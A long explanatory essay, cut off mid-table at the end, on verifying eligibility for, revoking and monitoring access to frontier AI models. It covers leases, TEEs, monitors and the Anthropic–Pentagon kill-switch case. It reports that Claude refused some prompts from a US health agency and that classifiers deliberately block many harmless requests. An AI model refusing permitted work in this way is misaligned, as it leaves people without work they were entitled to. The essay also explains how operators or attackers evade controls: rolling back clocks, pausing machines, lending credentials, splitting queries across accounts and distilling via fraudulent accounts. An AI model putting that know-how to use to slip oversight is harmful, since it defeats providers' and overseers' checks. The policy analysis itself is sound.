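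The issuer has seen the passport, the 7 and the 28, and the provider has seen the 5 and the 14. They can't match these records even if they cooperate, because other tokens with other masks would also have produced a 7. Real schemes use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret exponent. They also hash the token before signing it. Otherwise someone could forge a token by picking any number as the signature, cubing it, and presenting the result as the token.

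The provider keeps a list of used tokens so that each works only once. It must protect this list because someone who controls the machine could restore an older copy and reuse the tokens. Das raises this problem for any record of how much access a user has already had. The issuer can also change its signing key every week, so that unused tokens expire and people who have lost their status cannot get new ones.

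More flexible credentials contain several signed attributes, and the holder reveals only one of them. These credentials use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Someone could prove to one service that she is over 18 and to another that she is a permanent resident, without going back to the issuer.

With either method, a user's payment card, internet address or the text of her questions may still identify her. Anthropic also does not accept digital or mobile IDs for its identity check, although some of these can already disclose only one attribute of the holder.

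### Who is behind the request

The mathematics guarantees that the issuer signed the token for an eligible person, but it is much harder to establish that the same person is asking the question and will read the answer.

A French engineer working in California on a temporary visa would have been ineligible under the order of 12 June, and an honest issuer would have refused her a token for "citizen or permanent resident". Two weeks later she could have used Mythos 5 if her employer was on Lutnick's list, so she would have needed a credential that named her employer instead. The provider needs only minutes to change which attribute it checks, but issuing a new credential to everyone affected could take weeks. No credential would have stopped an eligible colleague from showing her an answer from Fable 5.

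A provider can authenticate a reseller of model access, but may know nothing about the reseller's customers. Each customer could attach a token to a query, but a dishonest reseller might take tokens from eligible customers and use them for someone else. To prevent this, the customer can use the hash of a new public key as the token and sign the query with the matching private key. The provider then rejects the token if the reseller attaches it to a different query.

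Identity checks do not help if the eligible person is willing to cheat. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to American AI services to people in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially. When fake documents fail, agents recruit people in low-income countries to pass the checks in person with their own documents and faces. The account then goes to somebody else.

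Anonymous tokens could make this kind of lending harder to detect. A provider may notice when a named account seems to be in use in ten cities at once, but if the tokens are unlinkable, it can't tell that the ten requests were made with one person's tokens. The issuer can limit the damage by capping the number of tokens each person gets per week. It can also require a private key that never leaves the owner's phone, so that the owner can't lend the credential without lending the phone.

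An autonomous agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, has no nationality. Its owner can sign a statement that lists the agent's public key, the model it may use, the maximum number of queries and an expiry date. The agent signs each query with its private key. The provider checks the owner's eligibility, the owner's statement and the agent's signature. If the agent passes work to a second agent, it can pass on some of its permissions but cannot add to them.

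It is still unclear whose nationality counts under export rules when a company's agent checks code for staff in three countries. The signatures show who authorised the agent but not who reads its report. Greenberg Traurig warns that the rules could extend to foreign employees who use a model indirectly in this way. The government would have to decide whether to go by the nationality of the agent's owner or of everyone who receives its work, and the company would have to enforce that rule inside its own systems, where the provider cannot check.

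### One model with two levels of access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who has an account. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. A security team with access to Mythos 5 has fewer requests blocked.

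This arrangement lets the provider approve a new partner without training or delivering another model. However, anyone who took over a partner's account could use the stronger cyber capabilities.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies that maintain critical infrastructure so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* describes those eligible for Mythos 5 as selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. Applicants could not tell from these categories alone whether they would qualify.

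The government's list was no clearer, since the Commerce Department did not say how many organisations would get Mythos 5 or how it had chosen them, according to GovConWire. An automatic check cannot replace a decision like this. A credential could prove that an organisation is on the list, but people outside the government cannot work out what an organisation must do to join.

According to Semafor, US officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic and the government could both be certain of a company's identity and still disagree about whether it should have access.

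The government kept some influence after the formal controls ended. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials to extend Mythos 5 to other American and foreign partners. Like Mythos 5, its successor Mythos 5.1 is open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

OpenAI has done something similar. On the day of Lutnick's letter, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, then released it more widely in July. OpenAI also restricts access to the cyber capabilities of its later model GPT-6 Astra.

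An executive order of 2 June sets the framework for these early releases. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, but according to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. After what happened to Fable 5, a developer might reasonably feel it has little choice but to follow it.

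### Stolen keys and false accounts

Most programs authenticate with an API key, a secret string they send with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI keys through its software suppliers. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and their requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

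A provider can make such theft harder by requiring each request to be signed with a private key that stays inside a chip in the customer's machine. Because the thief can't copy the key, they have to control that machine while making requests. The signature doesn't stop requests from accounts that were opened fraudulently.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Much of their access came through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests.

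In June 2026 Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter said that operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to extract responses from Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The table combines both sets of allegations, and its list of the skills targeted in the Alibaba case comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

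| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Skills they allegedly tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding and use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering; reasoning by agents |

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has campaigned for stricter export controls. Anthropic says it identified the three companies it accused in February from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure behind the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The evidence for large networks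 of false accounts seems fairly good, since Anthropic can count its own accounts, but outsiders have less basis for judging who controlled them.

Such accounts are hard to spot partly because each one may send no more requests than an ordinary user. The Alibaba campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over 45 days, an average of about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily send. Anthropic found the earlier campaigns by comparing accounts with one another, which it could do only because it had records of their requests.

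### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The copier sends the original model a prompt x and receives an answer y. After collecting many such pairs, the copier adjusts the weights of its own model to make the original's answers more likely. In simplified form, training minimises

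−Σ log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the copier's model gives to the answer y after the prompt x, and the sum runs over all the pairs. The copier's model gradually learns to answer such prompts as the original does. Its weights can be completely different, and it may have far fewer of them.

Sealing the weights does not prevent distillation, because a paying customer can use the model's answers as training examples for another model. A TEE can hide the weights from the bank that runs the machine, but it has to release the answer in a form that the user can read. Homomorphic encryption has the same limitation, because the user decrypts the answer.

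Sealing hides the model's internal calculations and can hide the probabilities behind each word. Access to this kind of information would make copying more efficient. Das proposes stricter controls on it, but concedes that someone allowed to collect ordinary answers can still train on them. Sealing can also make copying harder to notice, because a provider that can't see the queries can't look for thousands of similar prompts.

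The provider could limit the number of answers per account, so that a copier would need many accounts. With a limit of 500, the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case would have required 57,600 accounts, about twice as many as Anthropic reported. That is a modest obstacle if accounts are easy to create, but a much greater one if each account needs a different person with a genuine passport, so the limit's effectiveness depends heavily on identity checks. The same limit would be far too low for a software company that sends thousands of requests a day, and the provider would have to grant exceptions to its best customers.

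Restricting the strongest models to fewer users doesn't stop copying either. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. Uren thinks the June order would probably have stopped Chinese companies from copying the two models, but only because it stopped everyone from using them.

He also describes how a company can copy Claude without opening a false account or sending Claude a query itself. Chinese customers on the grey market may pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, partly because some resellers keep their customers' questions and Claude's answers and sell them to companies that train models. A student who buys cheap access to finish an assignment may supply training data without knowing it.

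## Turning a model off once it runs on someone else's machines

A provider that catches a customer copying its model or reselling access will want to cut that customer off. Revocation means withdrawing a customer's permission to run or query a model. It can be almost instant when the provider runs the machines, but it is slower and less certain when the customer runs them.

### Four ways to stop a customer

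A provider or cloud company that runs the model can close the customer's account. The service checks the account on every request, so the next request fails. Anthropic stopped all use of Fable 5 on its own service this way in June 2026.

If a model's weights are sealed on a bank's own server, the provider can withhold the decryption key the next time the model starts, but the copy already in memory keeps working. A bank that knows the provider will withhold the key has good reason not to restart, so it may postpone software updates and buy a backup power supply, and the model could run for months.

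The provider could instead send the running machine a command to stop, but the command has to cross the bank's network, and the bank can unplug the machine's network cable.

A lease solves this problem by allowing the model to run only for a fixed period unless the provider renews it. If no renewal arrives in time, the measured software inside the TEE stops answering and erases the weights from memory. The bank can't remove this check without changing the measurement, and blocking the network also blocks the renewal.

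| Method | When use ends | How the customer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | At the next request | Open another account, or use somebody else's |
| Withholding the next decryption key | At the next restart | Keep the machine running |
| Sending a stop command | When the command arrives | Disconnect the network |
| Letting a lease lapse | When the current lease runs out | Set back the clock, if the customer controls it |

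None of these methods retrieves weights that somebody has already copied.

### How long a lease keeps running

Suppose the bank has a 72-hour lease and its server renews it every 24 hours. A renewal at noon on Monday allows the model to run until noon on Thursday. If the provider revokes permission one minute later, the bank can still run the model for almost 72 hours. If the provider revokes it just before the next renewal, at noon on Tuesday, the bank has 48 hours left.

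In general, with a lease of length L and a renewal interval r, use continues after revocation for between

L − r and L

A provider should plan for the full L, because a customer that expects trouble may be able to renew just before the provider acts.

The same calculation shows how long a network failure the bank can survive. The model runs for another 72 hours if the connection fails just after a renewal, but only 48 if it fails just before one, so the bank can count on surviving an outage of up to 48 hours. Even that requires the software to keep retrying after a failed renewal instead of waiting a day between attempts.

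If the provider shortens the renewal interval and keeps the 72-hour lease, the bank can survive longer outages, but revocation is no faster in the worst case. To make it faster, the provider has to shorten the lease as well. The table shows what happens if the bank insists on surviving a 48-hour outage.

| Renewal interval | Shortest possible lease | Use after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 72 hours | 48 to 72 hours |
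| 6 hours | 54 hours | 48 to 54 hours |
| 1 hour | 49 hours | 48 to 49 hours |

The delay before revocation takes effect is at least 48 hours, however often the server renews. The software can't distinguish a provider's refusal to renew from a broken cable, so the bank can keep using the model after revocation for as long as it could during an outage.

If the provider's renewal server breaks down and stays down, customers on the 72-hour lease start losing the model after 48 hours, and all of them will have lost it after 72.

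### A clock that the operator cannot set back

The software can enforce an end date only if it can get the correct time. If it reads the time from the host computer, which the bank controls, the bank can set the clock back a day every day and keep the model running past Thursday noon.

The software can instead use a counter in the processor that the operator can't alter, and stop when the counter shows that 72 hours have passed since the last renewal. Such a counter typically resets when the power goes off, which is harmless if the machine needs a new key and lease after every restart. A machine that has to restart without a connection needs another safeguard, such as a protected clock with its own battery. A date saved on an ordinary disk isn't enough, because the operator could replace it with an older copy.

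The counter must also keep running while the virtual machine is paused. Otherwise the bank could pause the machine with 40 hours left and use those hours later.

The software could get a signed timestamp from a trusted server, but a machine that can reach that server can usually also reach the provider and renew the lease. The query budget in Mithril Security's prototype avoids the problem by counting queries instead of hours. But the provider then can't predict when use will end, since a customer with 10,000 unused queries could spread them over a year.

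### Licences for machines that never go online

Some customers keep their most sensitive machines "air-gapped", with no outside connection, but they could still bring in a signed licence on a memory stick. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose hardware that could enforce licences on such machines. They call it flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) and intend it mainly for international agreements on AI. It could, for example, require an owner to have an unexpired licence to run computations of a certain size.

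Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor, which could inspect and block everything going in or out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the hardware would wipe its secrets and permanently disable the chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. The secure processor would require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. The owner could compile the update from public source code. The chip would send information out only with the owner's permission and review.

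As with leases, a chip would keep running until its last update expired, but this would take longer. If each update lasted three months and the owner received one every month, the chip would run for two to three months after the updates stopped.

Petrie and colleagues worry that someone could use compulsory updates to impose ever stricter rules. They suggest that chips accept only updates signed by k of n authorised parties. This prevents a small group from adding rules, but if five of seven parties must sign, any three can switch the chips off by refusing to sign.

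Another proposed safeguard would address this by letting every chip return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, which might limit only how many chips work together. But an owner who had lost a licence could also return to those rules, and a small group of chips is enough to run many models. A provider that wants to revoke a particular model should therefore attach the expiry date to the weights. The proposal allows for this because it includes encrypting weights so that they work only on flexHEG devices and under specific rules.

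In 2024, Petrie and colleagues expected the research and development to take several years and were unsure how secure the finished version would be. They described a prototype, built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, as a starting point for other researchers. The finished version would have to withstand state-level attackers, and today's TEEs do not.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the kill switch

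In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) went to court partly over whether the company could switch off a model on a classified network. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude, since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

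On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk a few days later. The Defence Department argued in court that Anthropic might "attempt to disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour before or during military operations, according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. It cited, among other evidence, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

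Anthropic replied in April that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. On this account, the department runs a fixed copy. Anthropic also said that it had no kill switch and could not see how the department used the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. It said in the same report that the department could test models before deploying them.

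On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to the deployed model and that the government had backed away from claiming otherwise. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software that produces them can't block anything. The two prohibitions were purely contractual. The court's finding is better evidence than Anthropic's own statements because the government had strong reason to contest it. However, the judge relied on what the parties did not dispute, not on a technical inspection of the system.

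The court set aside the designation because it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. But the government had also acted under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard that case separately.

At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time". He was more concerned about the model the department would need three months later, which he expected to be totally different. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* also reports that the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer answered that if the department distrusted the company, it could simply stop buying from it. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence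 of malice and called the designation a "spectacular overreach".

On 25 September, the court ruled two to one for the government. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that "manipulate" in the 2018 law covers restrictions that a company trains into its model, even with good motives. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's answer on the kill switch: the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use.

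Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

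### The running copy and the next version

Anthropic and the majority could both be right about the technology. Anthropic can't reach the copy on the classified network, but it decides what to train into the next version and whether to supply it.

A model's training can obstruct a customer's work even if the provider has no remote access to the model. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Nobody at Anthropic had intervened in the agency's work, and the company helped to fix the problem when it found out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

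A customer that controls its own machines can test a new version of a model and keep the old one if the new one refuses too much. Testing will probably catch a model that openly declines a common task, but is much less likely to catch one that behaves differently only in rare circumstances.

The customer can also keep the old version if the provider stops supplying new ones. The customer loses nothing at first, but the old model becomes less useful as rivals and attackers get better ones. Withholding updates is therefore a slow form of revocation that needs no lease or clock. How quickly it takes effect depends on the task. A model that summarises documents may be good enough for years, while one that defends a network could be outmatched within months.

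The majority's worry about future versions is reasonable, but it applies to every AI company, since they all shape each new model through training. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the ruling could extend to any supplier that can push software updates or cut off a customer for not paying. On that reading, a lease would be an even clearer risk than Claude's training, because its purpose is to deny the customer the model. Providers may find models with leases hard to sell to the US military.

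### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular programming tool. The models ran on a service that OpenAI could technically close to Cursor at any time, so only the contract and OpenAI's own choices delayed the cutoff.

Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. Their contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract under Musk and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Musk's admission concerned distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor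 due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI.

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which it described as the maximum under the contract. During that period it withheld new models but let Cursor keep using the existing ones, although it had the power to cut those off too.

The cut-off would have closed Cursor's own account, but its users could still have reached OpenAI's models. Developers could have entered their own OpenAI keys in Cursor or gone through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI could still have refused individual developers. But the models' answers would have passed through software that SpaceX owned, so a competitor might still have been able to collect them.

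OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, now called Grok Build, gets the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies made it possible. The companies did not disclose the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*), so it is hard to tell who gave up more. OpenAI seems to have got better terms partly by threatening to cut off access.

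### Who should hold the switch

Customers object to remote shutdown mainly because they rely on the provider to stay neutral. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". A hospital that has organised its work around a model can't replace it quickly, so a provider that can turn the model off can use that power to demand more money or new conditions. Even the Pentagon, which wanted to stop using Claude, required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

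The best answer to this objection is that customers can limit the damage in advance by negotiating a long notice period and keeping a second supplier. Truell said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic promised to add capacity for Claude at Cursor. A long lease also gives some protection against sabotage. If criminals seize the renewal server but the provider recovers it within 48 hours, no bank on the 72-hour lease loses its model.

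A contract protects customers much less against a government. Anthropic had to obey the June order, whatever it had promised its customers. A foreign hospital with a leased model therefore has to trust the provider's government as well as the provider. It could ask that any one of several organisations in different countries, say three, be able to renew the lease. No single government could then stop the model by giving orders to one of them. But all three would have to refuse renewal to stop a hospital that really was misusing the model.

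The provider's case for a lease is that circumstances change after delivery. A competitor may buy the customer, thieves may steal the server, or researchers may discover that the model gives dangerous advice. Without an expiry date, the provider has to decide at delivery whether to trust whoever might control the machine for as long as it runs. The state has a similar interest in leases for models that could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon, because it may learn only after delivery that the customer is dangerous.

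The strongest objection to leases is that they work worst against the most dangerous customers. A hostile state that holds the machine can extract the weights and run them without the lease, and a criminal can do a lot of harm in 72 hours. The provider of a sealed model may also never learn that it has a reason to revoke the lease. A customer that fears being cut off can choose an openly published model instead.

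The case for leases still holds despite this reply, since most people who lose permission are not hostile states. An ordinary thief with a stolen server, or a company that keeps using a model after its contract ends, probably can't break a TEE. But the reply does suggest that lease lengths should vary. A short lease is worth the inconvenience for a model that could help build a weapon. For a hospital's medical assistant, an unexpected shutdown is probably more dangerous than a few extra weeks of unauthorised use, so a lease of a month or more makes more sense.

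When a lease expires, the measured software could finish the tasks already under way and then switch to an older, less capable model that needs no renewal. The hospital could go on treating patients with the older model while it argued with the provider.

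## Detecting misuse when the provider cannot read the queries

A provider can cut off a customer for misuse only if it detects the misuse, which it usually does by reading the customer's queries. But a provider that can read queries can also keep them, study them or pass them to somebody else, and the customer has little way of knowing.

Encryption doesn't remove this conflict, because inspection and snooping both need the readable text. It can change who or what reads the text, and how much they can report. A bank might accept a program that checks every query and raises an occasional alarm, but refuse to let the provider's employees read any queries.

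### Promises, contracts and locked doors

The weakest assurance of privacy is a provider's promise not to read the queries. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, by default, no employee can read the conversations the company keeps from business customers who use its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in some circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. These precautions are sensible, but Anthropic still has the text and decides who may review it.

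A zero-data-retention contract bars the provider from keeping prompts or answers once it has replied. The provider's machines still process them in readable form, so software can check each query as it arrives.

Zero data retention contracts have exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and its staff review them, because the law requires it to report such material. OpenAI may also make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer after giving written notice. If it does so to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

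Customers have the strongest assurance of privacy when the provider never has the key to decrypt their queries. To read a query, the provider would have to break the hardware or get different software approved.

The difference matters if a court orders a provider to hand over what a customer asked yesterday. A provider that has only promised not to read queries can comply. One that honoured a zero-retention contract has nothing to hand over, though it could start keeping records tomorrow. A provider that cannot read the queries can produce only encrypted data and details such as when the customer sent each query.

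### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect with the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and covers all "Mythos-class" models, including Fable. The rule affected businesses that had used Claude with zero retention. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Anthropic argued that some threats, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, become visible only across many requests. It later added that thieves had stolen business customers' login details, and that such theft is hard to detect without a record of normal behaviour.

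OpenAI agreed about the danger. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, giving the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the provider had to keep the records.

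In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same.

On 14 September, The Information reported that several large companies had restricted their use of Anthropic's models. Reuters summarised the report, which relied on unnamed sources:

- Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work.
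- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy with many government clients, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.
- Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention before it would offer the models through its own products.

None of these companies immediately responded to Reuters. The restrictions may have had more than one cause, because the customers feared that AI companies would both store their intellectual property and learn from it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. Palantir's demand for an irrevocable guarantee is understandable, since a customer that builds a product around zero retention is in trouble if the provider withdraws it.

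Anthropic is right that some misuse can be detected only with a record of earlier queries. But it doesn't follow that Anthropic has to hold that record, or that 30 days is the right length of time to keep it, since a patient attacker may take longer than a month.

### Records in the customer's own storage

OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. The next day an Anthropic employee, Sholto Douglas, appeared to confirm that his company was preparing something similar, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Anthropic announced this scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. As described earlier, it lets customers keep the logs under their own keys.

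Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic promptly deletes any temporary copy of a record once the record reaches the customer's storage. The cloud company then runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored records for signs of sophisticated attacks, for 15 minutes at a time, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

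If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the conversations, but not their text. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert, but can't open the conversations.

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers, in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly, even though the customer holds the keys. The format may be protected because the reasoning would help someone copy the model. Exame adds that the system doesn't automatically cover some other stored data, such as uploaded files and the results of bulk jobs.

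The 30-day rule remains the default for customers outside the new system. On 9 November, Anthropic extended it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to its *Covered Models*. For a limited time, eligible customers waiting to move to the new system can use the Fable models with zero retention in their own internal applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check their queries, but there are no stored conversations to compare. Anthropic has evidently decided that it can temporarily do without this comparison for some customers, so its earlier claim that retention was "essential" seems too strong.

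OpenAI's design divides the information similarly. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

A large bank can take on that burden because it has a trained security team and wants to know if a thief is using its account or if one of its AI agents has exceeded its instructions. A small company may have nobody who can investigate. If the company's own managers are behind the misuse, the full alert goes to the people responsible. The provider could still suspend the account, but it might not be able to tell a criminal from a firm that tests other companies' defences with their permission.

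These systems also protect only the stored copy. The provider's service still reads each query in order to answer it.

### Services that the company itself cannot read

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service designed to close that gap. The customer's software encrypts each query with a key generated inside a TEE, and the query stays encrypted until it reaches the TEE. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the TEE covers a virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU, and neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud company can read the prompts or answers. The customer's software checks the attestation before sending anything.

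Cohere can't read what customers ask, but it can still see when queries arrive, how large they are and which model they use, and whoever operates the machines can stop the service. This is enough to notice a sudden rise in traffic or act on a complaint. Cohere doesn't mention monitoring for misuse in its description of the design, but it acknowledges that attacks through side channels or physical access to the hardware remain a risk.

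Apple had introduced a consumer version, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It handles tasks too demanding for an iPhone or another Apple device. Apple designed the servers to discard each request after answering it and to prevent its own administrators from reading it.

According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), the designs from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil follow a common pattern. The user's device checks the attestation before connecting, as with Cohere's service, and the company must publish its software, or a log of every version, for outsiders to inspect.

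A service that summarises messages probably needs less monitoring than one that writes code and operates a computer, which may be why this approach spread first among consumer features. Google introduced its version in 2025 for Pixel phone features. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes OpenAI's plan to make private conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI was still testing such a system with early users, according to Metz. Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, but the system it launched that month hides stored records, not the queries its models are processing. Neither company seems to have made its strongest models generally available in a form that prevents it from reading users' queries.

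### A monitor inside the TEE

A provider that can't read queries can still run a monitor in the TEE alongside the model. Gloria Z suggests requiring every query to pass through safety filters there. The monitor, usually a classifier, processes the readable text, and the measured software limits what the monitor can send out.

It can send a refusal, which goes only to the user. It can release a count, such as 200 refusals among three million queries in a day, which helps the provider notice a trend without identifying anyone. Or it can raise an alarm that names an account, the category of harm and its severity.

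An alarm can carry very little. With ten categories and three levels, there are 30 possible alarms, plus silence. The most information that the monitor can release about one query is therefore

log₂(31) ≈ 5 bits

which is about enough to specify one letter of the alphabet. The provider could not reconstruct a conversation from that.

False alarms are the more serious difficulty. Suppose ten of a service's ten million daily conversations are dangerous, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags one in every 10,000 harmless conversations. It then raises about 1,009 alarms a day, of which about 1,000 are false. If the provider could read the conversations, its staff could check each alarm. If it can't, it must either suspend about 1,000 innocent users or wait for more evidence.

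Gloria Z proposes sending flagged conversations to a second private system, which would decide what to do. If this system dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept the nine correct ones, 19 alarms would remain, about half of them correct. The two classifiers would probably share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

Somebody still has to handle the remaining cases. A user who objects to a suspension could agree to show the provider the conversation, as OpenAI's business customers can, but an innocent user may be unable to do this if it contains a client's secrets. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such systems can improve both safety and privacy, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

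### Twenty queries from four accounts

A monitor that keeps no record of past conversations will miss a project whose individual parts look harmless. For example, someone planning to break into a company's network could split twenty questions evenly across four accounts, and an ordinary programmer might ask any one of those questions.

Assume that one user in a million has such a plan, and that each question is twice as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. If the questions are independent pieces of evidence, each one doubles the odds. After n questions, the odds of a harmful project are

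2ⁿ to 1,000,000

| Questions that the monitor can compare | Odds of a harmful project |
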